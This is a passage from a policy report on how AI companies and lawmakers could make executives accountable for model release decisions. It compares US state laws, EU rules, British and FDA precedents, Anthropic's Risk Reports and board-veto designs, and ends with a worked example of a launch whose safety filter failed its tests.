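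| Reports on internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Part of a wider report on each model |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
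| Internal power to block | Not required | Not required | Not required, but the company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable |

Neither state tells a company how to decide whether to release a model. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model. A company could meet that requirement with an advisory group whose objections its chief executive always rejects. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law against ten governance principles, including accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment.

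New York comes slightly closer to naming individuals. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires each large developer to give the state a first, second and third point of contact. But these people are responsible for receiving official inquiries, so a company could name three lawyers who had no part in any release. The law does let the state office that enforces it consider further reporting requirements, which could include how often a company's executives overrode a safety body.

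Both states penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so if a company writes a veto into the framework it files under the law, launching despite that veto becomes illegal. A cautious company lawyer would therefore suggest keeping the veto in a separate voluntary document, as Anthropic does with its joint sign-off. The laws would better support binding designs if they required a company to describe, in the enforceable document, any blocking power it advertises publicly.

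A duty of honesty may matter more for advisory bodies. Under both laws, a large developer may not make a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who told the public that the company's safety experts supported a launch they had objected to would probably break that rule, but the rule would not require the executive to mention the experts.

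California also protects some whistleblowers. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, employees can sue over retaliation for reporting, and the burden of proof shifts to the company once they make an initial showing. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports at least once a quarter with their officers and directors, except any who are accused. The law protects reports of lawbreaking or of a specific and substantial danger, so an employee who only thinks the executive weighed the risks badly might not qualify. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

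Of the three, the EU's rules do the most to separate roles. They prevent a company from making its head of research the person who monitors the risks of that research. Anthropic's chief science officer appears to serve as its Responsible Scaling Officer, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule if nobody else held the monitoring role. The EU's rules don't give the risk manager a veto, but under the AI Act the European Commission can itself require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

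American executives may end up facing less legal risk. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would override significant parts of state law and seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the federal government to block a model. According to thezvi, he also thought the bill had good provisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the criticisms at length.

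None of these penalties falls on a named person. British banking law shows how a legislature could change that. After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making", two of the excuses Thompson had examined. Since 2016, each senior manager at a bank has had to hold a written statement of her responsibilities, and regulators can punish her if something goes wrong in those areas and she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. But regulators have punished few other senior managers under these rules, and the effect on ordinary risk-taking is hard to measure.

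### Written overrides

A company can leave the final decision to an executive but require it in writing when it goes against the safety body's view. British ministries have long done this with spending. If a ministry's most senior civil servant thinks a payment would be improper, unworkable or poor value, they can ask the minister for a written instruction. The civil servant must then carry it out, but the minister answers for it, and the auditors who report to Parliament receive a copy.

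In June 2015 the Cabinet Office's senior official, Richard Heaton, objected to a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company, and two ministers instructed him to pay it. The charity closed within days of receiving the money. The instruction didn't prevent the mistake, but it made clear that the ministers were responsible for it.

A drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration is a closer parallel to a model release. Peter Marks, who ran the agency's centre for biological medicines, approved Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, in 2023 and widened its use in 2024, overruling staff reviewers both times. The agency published the reviewers' objections and Marks's reasons, so anyone could look up who had decided what. In 2025 two teenage patients died of liver failure after treatment, and the agency later restricted the drug. But Marks had left that spring after a dispute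 about vaccines, so the agency could no longer hold him to account.

An executive can avoid issuing a written override by pressing the officer to change "inadequate" to "adequate with monitoring", or by asking for her opinion in conversation instead of in writing. If overrides become routine, he may also sign them without much thought. An annual count would expose that problem, but a count of zero could mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

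### Sending disagreements to the board

Under automatic referral, a disagreement between the safety body and the executive goes to the directors without anyone having to decide to send it. American securities lawyers have worked under such a rule since 2003, after Enron collapsed. A lawyer who finds credible evidence of a serious violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, and then to the directors if she doesn't get an appropriate response. Because the rule makes reporting part of her job, it is less of a betrayal.

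The rule has been hard to enforce, because a lawyer who avoids noticing violations has little to report. An AI company would have the same difficulty with a safety officer who settles every dispute informally. The directors may also be slow or deferential, and referring a dispute to them achieves little if the launch goes ahead before they decide.

Directors may dislike receiving these disputes because each one creates a record of what they knew. That record benefits the public because, under the Caremark test, a board that receives a safety officer's objection and the chief executive's reply has to address them.

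### Published reasons: Anthropic's Risk Reports

Explaining a decision in public lets outsiders judge it, even though they can't reverse it. Anthropic's Risk Reports are the most developed example at an AI company. They cover every publicly available model and the riskiest models in internal use. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from rival models.

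In a Risk Report, Anthropic also has to say where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described, which of its safety goals it missed, and whether its earlier decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. GovAI values the reports partly because they let Anthropic state publicly that the industry's risks are too high while continuing to release models. But it doubts that such an admission would provoke the reaction that a broken promise to pause would have.

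According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in the report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen user requests and model outputs. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best tests had become too easy for the models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that his initial scepticism had been wrong because the company was revealing alarming facts it didn't have to disclose.

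But a company that chooses the subjects of its reports has to explain only those subjects. Hacking isn't one of the four dangers the policy covers, so it had no chapter and no rating in the August report, but rud.is counted it as the biggest cause of change in the document.

Outside reviewers can supply the dissent that a company's own account lacks. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) wrote that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the updated one described. Anthropic had therefore shared unpublished material with a critic and accepted changes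 to its reasoning. The review covered models that Anthropic had already released, so it could improve the explanation but came too late to inform the decision to release them.

Nothing comparable exists for disagreement inside the company. When the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates, it publishes how each member voted, and members in the minority can explain their votes. An AI company could also publish the vote and a short reason, though it would have to withhold details that could help attackers. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), an annual account of progress towards its mission, ends with commentary from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees who had opposed a release could say so there.

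Advisers may be less frank if they know their dissent will be published, but delaying publication by six months or leaving out the dissenter's name would help.

### Board approval above a capability level

In a 2026 GovAI publication, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund suggested that Anthropic could require board sign-off before it deploys models above a certain capability level. They listed this among commitments that would impose relatively little burden and meaningfully increase accountability.

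Anthropic's directors and trustees currently have a vote only when a decision depends heavily on what rivals are doing, and whether it does is a matter of opinion. A capability level is easier to check, particularly if outside testers can measure it. The proposal would also tie the directors' approval to a particular model instead of a periodic report.

The proposal's weak point is the measurement. GovAI describes how Anthropic's old thresholds discouraged the company from declaring that a model had crossed them, because doing so triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. A board vote is far less disruptive than a pause, so the temptation would be smaller, but a team in a hurry might still prefer a test that puts its model just below the threshold. A low threshold would help but require more votes. The proposal also applies to deployment, and a company could use a powerful model internally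 for months before considering a release.

Requiring the board's approval also spreads responsibility for a release across more people, since a chief executive whose directors voted for a launch can share the blame with them. Each director's responsibility would be clearer if the minutes recorded votes by name, along with the material the directors had read beforehand.

The company can also change the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise it, although readers could easily have thought it was committing itself irrevocably. Under Anthropic's rewritten policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. The executives therefore couldn't drop a requirement for board sign-off without the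 board's consent.

### A veto that the board can lift

European banks offer a model for giving a safety officer a veto without making her the final authority. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on internal governance allow a bank to let its head of risk veto decisions made below the level of its management body, such as approving a large loan. A bank that does this has to define what the veto covers, how a manager can appeal, and how the management body gets involved. EU law also prevents a bank from removing its head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise its executives. Executives whose decisions she blocked therefore can't fire her on their own, though she can still lose her job for bad judgment.

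For an AI company, this design would provide an appeal to the directors, which Anthropic's joint sign-off lacks. It would also address the worry about an unelected officer, since the directors could overrule her within days. She would have a reason not to refuse too often, because a board that keeps lifting her vetoes will eventually ask whether she is right for the job.

An executive could get round the veto by having the board make the decision itself, since the veto covers only decisions made below board level. He could also leave the officer in place and cut her staff, or wait for her term to end. A board that trusts the chief executive completely will lift every veto he asks it to. The design then works like a written override with more signatures, though it still leaves a record of who approved what.

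### The launch on the 20th, with a signed override

In the invented launch at the start of this report, a filter leaked in 9 of 60 attempts against a target of 1 in 60, and the repair would take three weeks. Suppose the company combines a written override with automatic referral. The safety officer finds the safeguards inadequate and recommends releasing only to vetted customers. The chief executive may overrule her, but he must sign a statement of his reasons, which goes to the outside directors with her report. The launch then waits three full days. If he signs on Monday the 16th, the directors have until the end of Thursday to stop it.

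| Who | What they have to explain | To whom | What could happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety officer | Why 9 in 60 is too many, and which result would satisfy her | Outside directors | They could replace her, for stated reasons |
| Chief executive | Why he wants to launch with a filter that he knows leaks | Outside directors | They could stop the launch or, in the end, dismiss him |
| Outside directors | Why they let the launch go ahead, or why they stopped it | Shareholders, and regulators if the company broke its framework or suffered a reportable incident | Shareholders could sue them for ignoring a warning |

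The chief executive would find the statement uncomfortable to write. "Our customer has planned an event" is a weak reason to set against the test results. "Rival models leak more" is a better one, but a director can ask for the evidence. After reading his own draft, he might well choose the release to vetted customers. The directors would then receive nothing, and there would be no record that the rule had changed his decision.

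The officer needs a rule as well. If she recommends a hold and the chief executive accepts it, no disagreement reaches the board, and nobody asks whether the three weeks were necessary. The company could have her write down in advance what she expects the repaired filter to achieve, and compare her prediction with the new test results. If the engineers find in the first week that the nine successful attacks all relied on one trick that an attacker could use only in the test environment, the hold was a mistake, though perhaps a reasonable one, and she should have to explain it to the same directors.

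The chief executive could still spend the weekend persuading her to call the filter "adequate with monitoring", so that they no longer disagreed by Monday. The company could prevent this by making the failed test trigger the referral. A result of nine leaks against a target of one would then go to the directors even if the two of them agreed, and both would have to explain why they thought the model was ready.
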